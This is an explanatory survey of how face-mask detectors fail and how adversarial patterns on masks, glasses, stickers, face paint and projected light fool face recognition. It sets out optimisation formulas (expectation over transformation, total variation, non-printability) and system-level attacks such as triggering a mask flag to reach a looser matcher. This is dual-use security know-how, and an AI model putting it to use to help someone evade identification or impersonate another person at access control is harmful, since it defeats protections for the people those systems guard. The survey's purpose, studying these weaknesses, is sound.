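A mask detector learns the visible features that separate masked from unmasked faces in its training data. If most of the masks are plain, a smooth area of one colour below the eyes becomes strong evidence of a mask, and lips and nostrils become strong evidence of a bare face. A patterned mask lacks the smooth area. A faced mask, which is printed with the lower half of a face, also shows lips and nostrils, so it resembles the training examples labelled "unmasked".

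A simplified detector with made-up weights illustrates the difference. It adds 3 to m − u for a smooth, single-coloured area, adds 1 for visible ear loops, and subtracts 3 for lips and nostrils.

| Lower face | m − u | Probability of a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mask with ear loops | 4 | 0.98 |
| Patterned mask with ear loops | 1 | 0.73 |
| Faced mask with ear loops | −2 | 0.12 |
| Bare face | −3 | 0.05 |

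At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector finds the patterned mask but misses the one printed with a face. If the operator raises the cut-off to 0.9 to avoid false alarms, the detector misses both. These errors can occur without an adversarial pattern on either mask.

Zhu and colleagues argue that existing detectors are trained only on solid-coloured masks. This criticism clearly applies to MaskedFace-Net, which uses blue medical masks, but it is probably overstated for MAFA, which labels simple and complex masks separately and includes a wide range of coverings. Faced masks, which have a mouth printed on the fabric, are a more serious gap, because training on a few patterned masks does not prepare a detector for them. In Zhu and colleagues' digital tests, a detector found about 91% of plain masks but only 28% of faced masks, even with no adversarial pattern added.

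### Mask handling in deployed products and standards

Phone unlocking is the most familiar example. In 2022, Biometric Update's *Apple finally introduces periocular biometrics, mask detection for Face ID* reported that Apple was testing unlocking iPhones using features around the eyes. Users had to rescan their faces and turn the option on. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* states that the feature requires an iPhone 12 or later and a clear view of the eyes. When Face ID with a mask is in use, the phone always checks that the user is looking at it, which users can otherwise turn off.

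Apple says the chance that a random person could unlock the phone is less than 1 in 1,000,000, with or without a mask, when one appearance is enrolled. The chance is higher for twins and siblings who look like the user, and a mask raises it further. Apple does not state how often the phone wrongly rejects its masked owner.

Apple's *Biometric security* explains that Face ID uses neural networks for attention, matching and anti-spoofing, and works with an infrared image and a depth map. Neither guide discloses how the phone detects a mask, or whether it has a separate mask detector. Results for detectors that use ordinary colour photographs may not apply to Face ID.

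Software that checks image quality uses a similar idea before matching. In 2021, Gentric considered a mask check essential, although the international standard then in use did not specifically require one. Idemia's software looked only for sunglasses and protective masks, because its general detector for covered faces still raised too many false alarms. Gentric's presentation reports error rates but does not disclose the mask detector's architecture or training data.

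Newer standards take the more general approach. A draft that Yang (2023) presented for NIST has separate checks for a covered mouth and a covered face. The final standard, ISO/IEC 29794-5, appeared in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool*. Anyone can inspect its reference software, Open-source Face Image Quality (OFIQ).

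These checks measure how much of the face is covered by anything, so they can also respond to hands and veils, which a health-focused mask detector ignores. They still need rules about what counts as a covering. In eu-LISA's *OFIQ*, a guide from the EU agency that runs large border and security databases, opaque spectacle frames count but beards do not, and a coloured lens counts if its colour differs considerably from the skin. A mask printed in skin colours would be a useful test of these checks.

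The standard lets each operator decide how much of the face may be covered. *Occlusion Detection for Face Image Quality Assessment* (Carnap, Kurz and colleagues) outlines a way to choose this limit for a particular biometric system. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025) includes covered faces among the defects on which NIST tests quality-checking software. It notes that an operator could reject a photograph that fails a check or send it to a person for review.

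## How can a mask detector create new ways to attack the system?

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can try to interfere with it. A mask detector adds one, since a printed pattern may fool it. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010) made a similar argument about systems that combine several biometric traits in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*. These systems have more vulnerable points than systems that use one trait, and an intruder may get in by attacking only some of those points. But a new point of attack matters only if attacking it benefits the attacker, and someone who wants to avoid recognition seems to gain nothing by fooling a mask detector.

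### Why a detector alone cannot make evasion easier

Suppose that a watchlist camera compares faces exactly as before, and the detector only adds an alert when it finds a mask. To evade the system, a wearer now needs a mask that stops the recogniser from identifying them and that the detector also misses. Any such mask would have worked without the detector, so even a detector that misses every mask leaves the evader no better off.

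A good detector makes it much harder to evade the system with a mask. In Zhu and colleagues' digital tests, a plain medical mask stopped the recogniser from ranking the right person first in 26% of searches. The detector missed only about 9% of those masks, so it must have flagged most of the people the recogniser failed to identify.

This argument holds only if the flag adds an obstacle for attackers and changes nothing else. It fails if the flag changes how the system compares faces, or if people trust unflagged results more than they did before the detector was added.

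### Why the two failure rates should not be multiplied

Someone who wants to pass unnoticed needs both the recogniser and the mask detector to fail on the same image. Suppose a camera records 1,000 images of masked people on a watchlist, and the recogniser fails on 400 of them and the detector on 300. Multiplying the two rates (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12) gives 120 images on which both fail, but this is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that the detector is equally likely to miss a mask whether or not the recogniser fails.

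Now suppose 300 of the people wear a printed pattern and 700 wear plain masks. The detector misses every printed pattern and flags every plain mask. The recogniser fails on 280 of the people wearing the pattern and 120 of those wearing plain masks. The table gives the resulting counts, with the counts predicted by multiplication in brackets.

| | Flagged as masked | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 580 (420) | 20 (180) |
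| Not recognised | 120 (280) | 280 (120) |

The overall failure rates are still 40% and 30%, but 280 people pass unnoticed instead of 120. In general, if the recogniser fails at rate r and the detector at rate d, both can fail together at any rate between max(0, r + d − 1) and min(r, d), which here is 0 to 30%.

The same uncertainty remains when published results give only the separate rates. For faced masks without an adversarial pattern, Zhu and colleagues found that the recogniser failed to rank the right person first in 49% of searches, and that the detector missed 72% of the masks. If these failures were independent, both models would fail together 35% of the time, but the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 21% to 49%. An attacker who designs one pattern to fool both models aims for the top of that range.

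### What a missing flag can hide

In the invented case, the recogniser fails on 17% of the flagged images and 93% of the unflagged ones. An operator who assumes that an unflagged face is bare and the result reliable would be most confident about the mask wearers on whom the recogniser fails most often.

Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this because most unflagged images show bare faces. If the camera also records 9,700 images of bare-faced people on the watchlist and the recogniser misses 1% of them, the miss rate across all 10,000 unflagged images is only 3.8%.

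Despite the subset argument, a mask detector can make evasion easier in practice by giving guards false assurance. Before the detector was installed, a guard might have looked more closely at anyone with a covered face. If the guard now leaves that job to the software, a wearer who fools both the face recognition model and the detector also avoids the guard's check.

No published experiment appears to have measured how staff respond when a mask flag is absent. The nearest evidence is about identity labels. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) asked members of the public to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some participants saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from an algorithm but was random.

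When both faces were bare, these participants judged 79% to 81% of pairs correctly, depending on the label. When one face had a digital mask, they judged 63% to 70% correctly, but their average confidence did not change. The labels also influenced judgments more when one face was masked. Barragan and colleagues measured this influence with the criterion, a statistic for how much evidence a person needs before calling two faces the same. Switching the label shifted the criterion by 0.21 for bare faces and 0.45 for masked ones.

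People therefore relied more on the software when they could see less of the face, apparently without noticing. In a second study, participants were told how often the algorithm was right, and the shift for masked faces was smaller. It was 0.25 when the stated accuracy was 95% and 0.16 when it was 65%. The absence of a mask flag might have a similar effect, although it is a less direct hint than a verdict on identity.

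### Reaching a weaker matcher on purpose

The subset argument fails completely when a flag sends the image to a different matcher or threshold. Let F be the set of presentations (faces, photographs or anything else shown to the camera) that the full-face matcher accepts as a particular enrolled person. Let P be the set that the matcher for masked faces accepts, and M the set that the detector flags. A system without a detector accepts F. A system that treats flagged images separately accepts:

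(F \ M) ∪ (P ∩ M)

Here F \ M is the part of F that the detector does not flag. The attacker can now succeed through either matcher, and P may include faces that the full-face matcher would reject. For example, an impostor whose eyes resemble the target's, but whose nose and chin do not, could get in by wearing an ordinary mask. The detector would be working correctly, so making it more accurate would not help. If the full-face matcher accepts 1 stranger in 100,000 and the masked-face matcher accepts 1 in 10,000, a plain mask makes a stranger ten times as likely to get in.

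Systems that combine several biometric traits can have a similar weakness. According to *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (2016), faking one trait may be enough to fool the system if the rule for combining the scores does not allow for that possibility. The paper adds that some earlier studies may have exaggerated the danger because they assumed that a fake trait scores exactly as well as a genuine one.

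**The effect of a looser threshold.** An experiment in *Real Masks and Spoof Faces* (Fang, Damer and colleagues, 2021) suggests that setting both routes to the same false match rate (FMR) is not enough to make them equally secure. The team made printed photographs and screen replays from videos of 47 people. Some showed the person wearing a mask. For others, the team placed a real mask over an image of the person's bare face.

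Fang and colleagues compared these images with bare reference images of the same people. They set each recogniser's threshold at an FMR of 1%, once using bare probes and once using masked probes. The table gives the share of attack images that each recogniser accepted.

| Recogniser | Image of masked person, bare-face threshold | Image of masked person, masked-face threshold | Real mask over image, bare-face threshold | Real mask over image, masked-face threshold |
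|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 81.6% | 88.6% | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| VGGFace2 | 71.5% | 90.2% | 97.2% | 99.6% |
| SphereFace | 2.8% | 15.3% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

With the masked-face threshold, the FMR for ordinary strangers in masks stayed at 1%, but the system accepted more attack images of every type. An operator who looked only at the FMR would have thought the two settings equally safe.

High acceptance is unsurprising because the images show the right person. ArcFace and VGGFace2 accepted nearly all the images with a real mask at either threshold, so changing the threshold mattered most for SphereFace. SphereFace also worked poorly on masked faces, accepting only 20% of genuine users in masks at the masked-face threshold. Fang and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and used no mask detector, so their experiment measures how much a looser threshold helps an attacker, but not whether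 an attacker can make a detector apply one.

Recognition systems often add presentation attack detection (PAD), which checks that the camera sees a genuine live face. Fang and colleagues tested seven PAD methods trained only on bare faces. The median method rejected about 7% of genuine bare faces but nearly half of genuine masked ones. To reduce these false rejections, an operator might relax the check whenever the mask detector reports a mask, which would give attackers another reason to wear one. This is an inference, as the study did not test such a policy.

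Training on masked faces reduced these false rejections for most methods, but laying a real mask over a printed photograph or screen could still make the attack harder to detect. When DeepPixBis was trained on images of masked people but not on images with a real mask laid over them, it missed 0.7% of printed photographs of masked people and 2.9% of printed photographs with a real mask on top. For screen replays, it missed 1.9% and 6.4%, respectively.

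Detecting a mask can open a separate way to unlock a device. In 2021, Apple added a feature that lets a paired Apple Watch unlock an iPhone when its owner is wearing a mask. Trusted Reviews quotes the on-screen notice: "Apple Watch will unlock iPhone when any mask is detected." The phone then relies on the watch, rather than the face, as evidence of identity. The technology writer John Gruber, quoted in *iOS 14.5* (2021), found that his wife or son could unlock his phone, but only while wearing a mask and with his watch close by.

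Apple limits the risk with several conditions. These include that the phone must have been unlocked within the past 6.5 hours and that the watch must be no more than two to three metres away. The watch also alerts its wearer, who can lock the phone again. According to Apple, the feature now accepts sunglasses or ski goggles as well as masks.

Apple's later feature, Face ID with a mask, compares the area around the eyes. MacRumors' *Face ID With a Mask* reports that its testers could not get a phone to unlock for another person in a mask. This is mildly reassuring, but the page does not give the number of people who tried.

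No published experiment appears to have deliberately triggered a mask flag to reach a weaker face matcher. The attack is still an inference from the system's design, though Fang and colleagues' results on thresholds support it.

### Attackers who want the flag and attackers who avoid it

An adversarial pattern can affect only a matcher that uses the part of the image where the pattern appears. If the mask detector flags an image and the system sends it to a periocular matcher that ignores the lower face, a pattern on the mask loses most of its effect. An attacker wearing the pattern therefore wants to avoid being flagged, while an impostor in a plain mask wants to be flagged.

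This makes the detector's cut-off hard to choose. Raising it lets more printed patterns through to the full-face matcher. Lowering it catches more patterns but does not stop the impostor, whose plain mask triggers the flag at almost any setting.

The impostor's attack could last longer if it began at enrolment. Under Ngan and colleagues' integrated design, someone who enrols while wearing a mask could force every later comparison to use only periocular features, and might then share the entry with an accomplice who has similar eyes. This is also an inference from the design. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018) describes a related attack in which the attacker enrols an identity that belongs to no real person and uses it later.

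### Attacks by false alarm

When staff review flagged images, an attacker can try to trigger more flags than they can handle. Participants in Barragan and colleagues' study took 10 to 14 seconds on average to answer each question. At 12 seconds per face, one reviewer can check 300 faces an hour without a break. If 6,000 bare-faced people pass a camera every hour and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, the 300 false alarms alone take up all of that reviewer's time. At Idemia's rate of 0.28%, there would be about 17 false alarms an hour.

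Real masks can also fill the queue. A person could try to avoid scrutiny without fooling either model by arriving with a group in masks, or on a day when many people are wearing them. An overworked reviewer may dismiss alerts without looking, and an operator may raise the cut-off, which makes patterned masks easier to miss. Nobody seems to have tested any of this with mask detectors.

When a mask detector at a door or gate raises a false alarm, a bare-faced person is refused entry or sent to a manual check. If this happens often, staff may get used to overriding the detector, and they might then override it for an impostor too.

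Manual checks are also less reliable when someone wears a mask. In *Surgical face masks impair human face matching performance*, Carragher and Hancock (2020) added surgical masks to photographs and asked people whether two faces matched. The masks greatly reduced accuracy, to a similar degree for familiar and unfamiliar faces, and masking one face reduced it as much as masking both.

Staff may also fail to catch the errors of a weaker matcher. Barragan and colleagues showed participants masked pairs of different people. Participants wrongly judged them to be the same person 33% of the time when the pair was labelled "same person" and 13% when it was labelled "different people". For bare faces, the figures were 21% and 16%. A looser threshold could therefore create a false match that a reviewer is inclined to confirm. But the participants were members of the public, and half of the labels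 were wrong, far more than in a working system.

### Watchlist cameras, doors and phones

The value of these attacks depends on what happens after a non-match. *FaceSec*, a framework by Tong, Chen and colleagues for testing recognition systems, describes an attacker by four things: the kind of change they make to the image, what they know about the system, whether they want evasion or impersonation, and whether they must fool the system with one image or many. A mask detector can affect both the attacker's knowledge and the outcome.

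A watchlist camera gives no visible response when a person does not match, and the person walks on. Zolfi and colleagues designed their mask for this setting, so that the system would treat every wearer as an unknown person. An alert from the mask detector may be the only sign that a suspect has passed, so an evader has good reason to fool both the detector and the face recognition model. The lack of a response also makes the attack harder to prepare, because the evader cannot tell whether a mask has worked. If the system visibly responds to the detector's alerts, for instance by asking people to uncover their faces, an attacker could learn which masks escape detection.

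A door controlled by face recognition refuses anyone it can't match, so a mask that makes its wearer unrecognisable and escapes the detector is useless there unless it also makes the wearer match someone else. Some targets are harder to impersonate than others. In *Stealthy Physical Masked Face Recognition Attack via Adversarial Style Optimization*, Gong, Dong and colleagues (2023) report a white-box digital test in which a PGD attack made wearers match one celebrity 49% of the time, another 9% and a third 4%.

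Some doors compare each visitor with everyone enrolled, without asking for a card or a name. The attacker then needs to match only one person, and it does not matter which. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* gives a former version of NEXUS, a border programme run by Canada and the United States, as a real system where this could have mattered. If each comparison has a false match rate f and the gallery holds N people, the chance of at least one false match is:

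1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. With 1,000 people enrolled, an f of 1 in 100,000 gives a stranger about a 1% chance of getting in. If wearing a plain mask sends the stranger to a matcher with an f of 1 in 10,000, the chance rises to about 9.5%. The same weakness in a matcher therefore adds much more risk at such a door than at a gate that checks one passport.

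A phone compares each face only with its owner's, and it limits the number of attempts. According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, an iPhone requires the passcode after five failed matches. Face ID with a mask also stops working 6.5 hours after the last successful unlock, which limits how long a thief can use it. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock the phone at less than 1 in 1,000,000, so the chance within five tries would be below about 1 in 200,000. But Apple says false matches are more likely for siblings who look like the owner and among children under 13.

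## How does an adversarial pattern work on a physical object?

A pattern that fools a recogniser as an image file often stops working once someone prints and wears it, because the attacker may not control the angle or lighting of the photograph the recogniser receives. Researchers therefore design physical patterns to work in many photographs, across different angles and lighting.

### Why printing weakens a digital attack

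In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tested a digital attack that could alter any pixel on the face. It succeeded in every attempt at evasion and impersonation, and changed each pixel by only 1.7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times the change made by the attack.

A printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, and it shifts many of those it can. The camera then adds blur and noise, adjusts the colour balance and compresses the picture. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide identity, reports that early patterns lost much of their effect because their designers had not modelled these changes.

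The pattern changes further when someone wears the object. Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, point out that a sticker bends around the face and rarely sits exactly where its designer intended. The wearer's pose and expression also change from one video frame to the next.

A camera captures less fine detail when the face is farther away. If a face 15 centimetres wide spans 30 pixels in the video frame, each pixel covers about 5 millimetres, and any finer detail blurs into its surroundings. Enlarging the face to the recogniser's input size does not restore that detail.

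### Optimising for many views at once

The usual remedy is to include these changes in the optimisation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method as expectation over transformation (EOT). An attacker who uses it looks for the pattern that works best on average over many randomly altered views. For evasion with a wearable object, the objective is:

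minimise over δ: E[ cos( f(t(x_δ)), e_own ) ], with x_δ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ δ

Here x is a photograph of the wearer, δ is the pattern, and M is a map of the image that equals 1 where the object covers the face and 0 elsewhere. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so x_δ shows the pattern on the object and the original photograph everywhere else. t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a blur or a change in brightness, and E is the average over all the transformations the attacker wants to allow for. For impersonation, the attacker maximises the average similarity to e_target instead.

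The attacker can't compute the average over every possible view, so each step averages the gradients from a small random batch of views and updates the pattern, much as in projected gradient descent. M replaces the limit ε, restricting where the image can change rather than how much.

The table shows why the average matters, using invented similarity scores between a wearer and their own stored embedding for three patterns. The wearer evades recognition when the score is below the threshold of 0.4.

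| View | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Head turned | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Dim light | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

An attacker who considers only the front view would choose A, which has the lowest score there but fails in the other two views. B has a higher score than A from the front but a lower average, and it evades recognition in all three views. An attacker using EOT would choose C, which has the lowest average but fails in dim light. The pattern with the lowest average similarity therefore may not work in every view, or even in the most views.

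Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on a network that classifies everyday objects. They made adversarial versions of 1,000 images and applied 1,000 random transformations to each. On average, the network gave the attacker's chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make the network label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the network labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and correctly labelled it a turtle twice. For a baseball designed to be labelled an espresso, the attack worked in 59 of 100 photographs.

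Athalye and colleagues found that making a pattern work in a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. Someone designing a mask or a pair of glasses has a fixed area and may already be using the strongest printable colours, so covering more conditions can make the pattern less effective in each one, as with B's weaker result from the front.

Optimising for a wider range of conditions can still be worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues optimised forehead stickers with and without changes in lighting and facial expression, then tested them on three wearers. Including both kinds of change lowered the average similarity to the wearer's own reference image from about 0.47 to 0.39 under varied lighting, and from about 0.46 to 0.38 with varied expressions.

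Researchers disagree about how to weight the conditions. Zheng and colleagues start with easy ones and gradually add harder ones. In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) instead sample the hardest conditions most often. In their own comparison, this raised the success rate by at most 2.3 percentage points and twice lowered it slightly. The choice of conditions seems to matter more than their weighting.

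### Keeping the pattern smooth and printable

Attackers often add two penalties to the objective. The first is total variation (TV), which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Sharif and colleagues define it for a pattern δ as:

TV(δ) = Σ √( (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

The subscripts i and j give a pixel's row and column, and the sum runs over the whole pattern. TV is low for a pattern with large, even areas and high for one that looks like static.

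A row of four pixels shows why smoothness helps. Suppose one pattern has brightness values 0, 1, 0, 1 and another has 0, 0, 1, 1. The differences between neighbours total 3 in the first row and 1 in the second. If the camera is so far away that each pair of pixels merges, the first row becomes 0.5, 0.5, a uniform grey, while the second becomes 0, 1 and keeps its contrast. Sharif and colleagues add that a smooth pattern also looks less suspicious because natural images are mostly smooth.

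The second penalty is the non-printability score (NPS). For a pixel with colour c, Sharif and colleagues multiply its distances from every colour in a set P of printable colours:

NPS(c) = Π |c − p|, over all p in P

The score is 0 if c is in the set, because one of the distances is then 0. If a printer could produce only the grey levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel at 0.5 would score 0, while pure white at 1.0 would score 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. The score for the whole pattern is the sum of its pixels' scores.

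With both penalties, the attacker minimises:

average similarity + λ₁ · TV(δ) + λ₂ · NPS(δ)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much similarity reduction the attacker gives up for a smoother or more printable pattern. If they are too high, the best solution is a plain, printable colour that has little effect on the recogniser.

Zheng and colleagues train a small network to predict how each digital colour will look after printing and photography, and use its predictions during optimisation. In a test with three wearers, average similarity was 0.90 without a sticker, 0.29 with a sticker made without this colour model, and 0.23 with one made using it. Correcting the colours lowered similarity for all three wearers, but the uncorrected stickers had already produced most of the drop.

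### Modelling the face in three dimensions

When a person turns their head, one side of the pattern narrows, part of it may disappear behind the nose, and the shadows move. A three-dimensional face model can simulate these effects, which rotating or shifting a flat picture does not reproduce.

Such a model separates the face's shape from its texture, the colours on its surface. A program called a renderer calculates how the face would look from a given viewpoint in a given light. Athalye and colleagues note that, in a simple renderer with everything else fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The attacker can therefore calculate how a change in the texture affects the rendered picture and the recogniser's output.

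Yang and colleagues built a simulator of this kind from photographs of 200 people. Their attack, Face3DAdv, keeps the shape fixed and changes the texture only where the object sits. The table gives its success rate for impersonation with eyeglasses against ArcFace. The attack used ArcFace's internals, and the simulated heads turned by up to 15 degrees in each direction.

| What varied in the test | Pattern made without transformations | EOT with flat transformations | Face3DAdv |
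|---|---|---|---|
| Head tilted up or down | 76% | 87% | 94% |
| Head turned sideways | 90% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Lighting | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| All three together | 48% | 74% | 81% |

The pattern made without transformations worked fairly well under each single change but failed more than half the time when all three conditions varied together. Testing one condition at a time can therefore make a pattern look more reliable than it is. Flat transformations gave most of the improvement on these photographs. On a second, higher-quality set, the success rate under combined changes was 46% without transformations, 58% with flat ones and 80% with the three-dimensional method, which gave most of the gain.

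Yang and colleagues used the same simulator to make the Face3DAdv patterns and to test them, which favours their method. They report that the simulator approximates physical results well, but a small error in how it draws shadows or curved surfaces could make the patterns less effective on real wearers without lowering the simulated scores.

### Making one pattern work on several models

EOT makes a pattern less dependent on one view, but the pattern may still depend on one recognition model. Averaging over several models, as Zolfi and colleagues did, reduces this dependence. With K models, the objective for evasion becomes:

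minimise over δ: (1/K) Σₖ E[ cos( fₖ(t(x_δ)), eₖ ) ]

Here fₖ is the kth model and eₖ is the wearer's stored embedding from that model. Each model needs its own because embeddings from different models can't be meaningfully compared.

This approach, called an ensemble attack, rules out patterns that exploit a peculiarity of just one model. It probably helps most when the substitute models differ in design and training data, because near-copies of one network may share the same peculiarity, and a pattern that fools them all may still fail on the target. Wei and colleagues describe EAP, an impersonation attack that combines an ensemble with random changes in scale and resolution.

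Restricting the pattern to features that resemble parts of a real face can also improve transfer. GenAP, an earlier method that Yang and colleagues used for comparison, does this by searching among the outputs of a face-generating network. The idea is that different recognition models respond similarly to real facial features, but not to arbitrary textures.

Yang and colleagues' results support this. They made one version of Face3DAdv that changes pixels freely and another that searches among generated faces. On ArcFace, the model they were made on, the two had similar success rates under combined changes, 81% and 84%. The face-like patterns transferred better to models the attack had not used, succeeding 20% of the time on CosFace and 32% on FaceNet, compared with 8% and 15% for the free-pixel version. Even so, impersonation with the face-like patterns failed on these models more than two-thirds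 of the time.

### The main carriers before 2025

Researchers have put adversarial patterns on many objects besides masks. Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames were the first prominent example. Three of the researchers wore printed frames that covered about 6% of the image and tried to fool two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. All three evaded both networks in at least 80% of their photographs, though one of them needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to evade the 10-person network. He was the only person whose training photographs showed glasses, so the network may have associated glasses with him.

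Impersonation was less consistent. Of six attempts to pass as a particular person, four succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs and two in about 16%. When the team counted only high-confidence matches, one of the 88% results fell to 48%, and both of the 16% results fell to zero. The team took the photographs at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, and the subjects kept a neutral expression.

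Those networks chose from a fixed list of names instead of comparing embeddings. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), AdvHat's developers showed that the original glasses did not work on state-of-the-art models. AdvHat, a later attack, used a rectangular sticker on a hat, which gave it a larger area than the glasses.

In 2021, Zheng and colleagues tested forehead stickers against ArcFace on ten people. The average similarity between each wearer and their own reference image fell from 0.92 to 0.31, compared with 0.38 for AdvHat. For impersonation, the average similarity to the target rose from 0.09 to only 0.30. The camera moved by no more than 5 degrees sideways and 2 degrees vertically, so the study does not show how well the stickers work when someone turns their head further.

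Stickers are also hard to place precisely. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) addressed this by optimising several stickers over simulated changes in distance, angle and brightness. Wei and colleagues instead use ordinary decorative stickers and optimise only their placement on the face.

Make-up attracts less attention than a patterned sticker. AdvMakeup, from 2021, used a generative network to design natural-looking eye shadow that misleads the recogniser. A make-up design may have to be tailored to the wearer. One later lipstick attack required photographs of both the attacker and the target, and a new optimisation for each attacker.

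Projected light leaves nothing on the face and can change instantly, but it must land in the right place with the right colours. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a projection attack that its developers tested on 50 people, against two open-source systems and one commercial one. Skin and room lighting alter the projected colours. ProjAttacker (2025) models both, as well as the camera's image processing.

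In 2023, AT3D used a textured surface, 3D-printed to fit over part of the face. The method optimised a small set of numbers that describe a face's shape and colour, instead of adjusting every point on the surface. Wei and colleagues credit this with making the attack work better on models it was not optimised against. Unlike a flat sticker, the surface has depth, but making one requires special equipment and a careful fit.

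### A forehead patch tested in 2025

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, made a forehead patch without gradients, using only the similarity score that a model returns for two images. Their method, GaP, starts with a blank patch, tries adding blurred spots at random, and keeps the one that lowers the similarity most. This took roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries to an ArcFace model. The patch is grey and has matching left and right halves.

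The search used only two photographs of the same person, without random transformations. The patch still worked on camera, perhaps because its soft spots are already smooth and lose little when the picture blurs. A grey pattern also has fewer colours that could print incorrectly.

In digital tests, the grey patch made ArcFace reject 80.7% of same-person pairs, compared with 70.1% for a full-colour version. Grey patterns are a subset of colour patterns, so the best colour pattern must be at least as effective as the best grey one. The gap therefore comes from the search, which has many more patterns to try when it includes colour.

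In the physical test, ten people wore the patch and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, while moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. Each video lasted 60 seconds. The team added reference photographs of the participants to two large face collections. The table gives the share of frames that each model matched to the wrong person.

| Model and setting | First collection | Second collection |
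|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, indoors | 63.4% | 66.6% |
| ArcFace, outdoors | 65.5% | 71.6% |
| FaceNet, indoors | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| FaceNet, outdoors | 96.0% | 99.4% |

The patch worked better on FaceNet, which the search had never used, than on ArcFace, which it had queried thousands of times. Digital comparisons suggest that FaceNet is easier to mislead, although Kaznacheev and colleagues present the result as strong transferability. When they covered the forehead with a piece of another person's forehead, without any optimisation, FaceNet rejected 68.2% of same-person pairs and ArcFace only 5.7%. The published physical results also lack a comparison with the same people wearing a plain patch or no patch, so the pattern may not have caused all of FaceNet's errors.

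A frame-by-frame rate can also overstate how well someone avoids recognition by a video system. If recognition had an independent 65% chance of failing in each frame, it would fail in all of ten frames only about 1.3% of the time. Real frames are not independent, because pose and lighting persist between them, so the true chance of going unrecognised would be higher. The patch is easy for a person to notice. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not test it when slightly misplaced or against transformers, a newer type of network that relates distant parts of an image to one another.

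### Painted patterns tested in 2026

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested face paint in patterns of stripes or chevrons against both transformers and convolutional networks, the older type, which build up features from small neighbouring areas. The optimisation adjusts the few numbers that set each pattern's colours, widths and angle, instead of individual pixels. The resulting shapes are simple enough to paint by hand, and for most of the models, small errors in colour or angle changed simulated accuracy by less than one percentage point.

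The team optimised patterns on one model at a time and then looked for those that also worked on others. After simulated tests on ten models, they chose three patterns to paint on 20 people. One was random, one had optimised colours and shapes, and one had a restricted range of colours. They took 1,120 photographs, some without paint, in five poses and at two distances. The table shows how accurately the models recognised two photographs as the same person.

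| Model | Type | No paint | Random pattern | Best pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet18 | convolutional | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| IResNet100 | convolutional | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| EdgeFace | transformer | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| SwinFace | transformer | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| TransFace | transformer | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| IResNet50 | convolutional | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| IResNet50, synthetic faces (IDiff-Face) | convolutional | 98.6% | 90.7% | 78.7% |
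| IResNet50, synthetic faces (SFace) | convolutional | 98.9% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | convolutional | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | convolutional | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| Average | | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The random pattern lowered average accuracy by about 5 points and the best optimised pattern by about 19, so most of the effect came from the design rather than the paint alone. The pattern with restricted colours was nearly as effective as the best one, lowering average accuracy to 82.8%.

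Five of the ten models stayed above 90%, including all three transformers, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers resist such patterns better than convolutional networks do. The tests on people do not clearly support this, because two convolutional networks, IResNet18 and IResNet100, did better than every transformer against the best pattern. Size does not explain the results either. IResNet50, which is between those two networks in size and was trained on the same face dataset, did much worse.

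Optimising on TransFace produced the best pattern, but TransFace still recognised 90.7% of the painted pairs. One version of FaceNet recognised fewer than half, although FaceNet was not used to make that pattern. The forehead patch also worked better on FaceNet than on the model used to make it. In both studies, the weakness of the target model mattered more than whether the attacker had used it to design the pattern. A high success rate on FaceNet is therefore poor evidence that a pattern will fool a more robust system.

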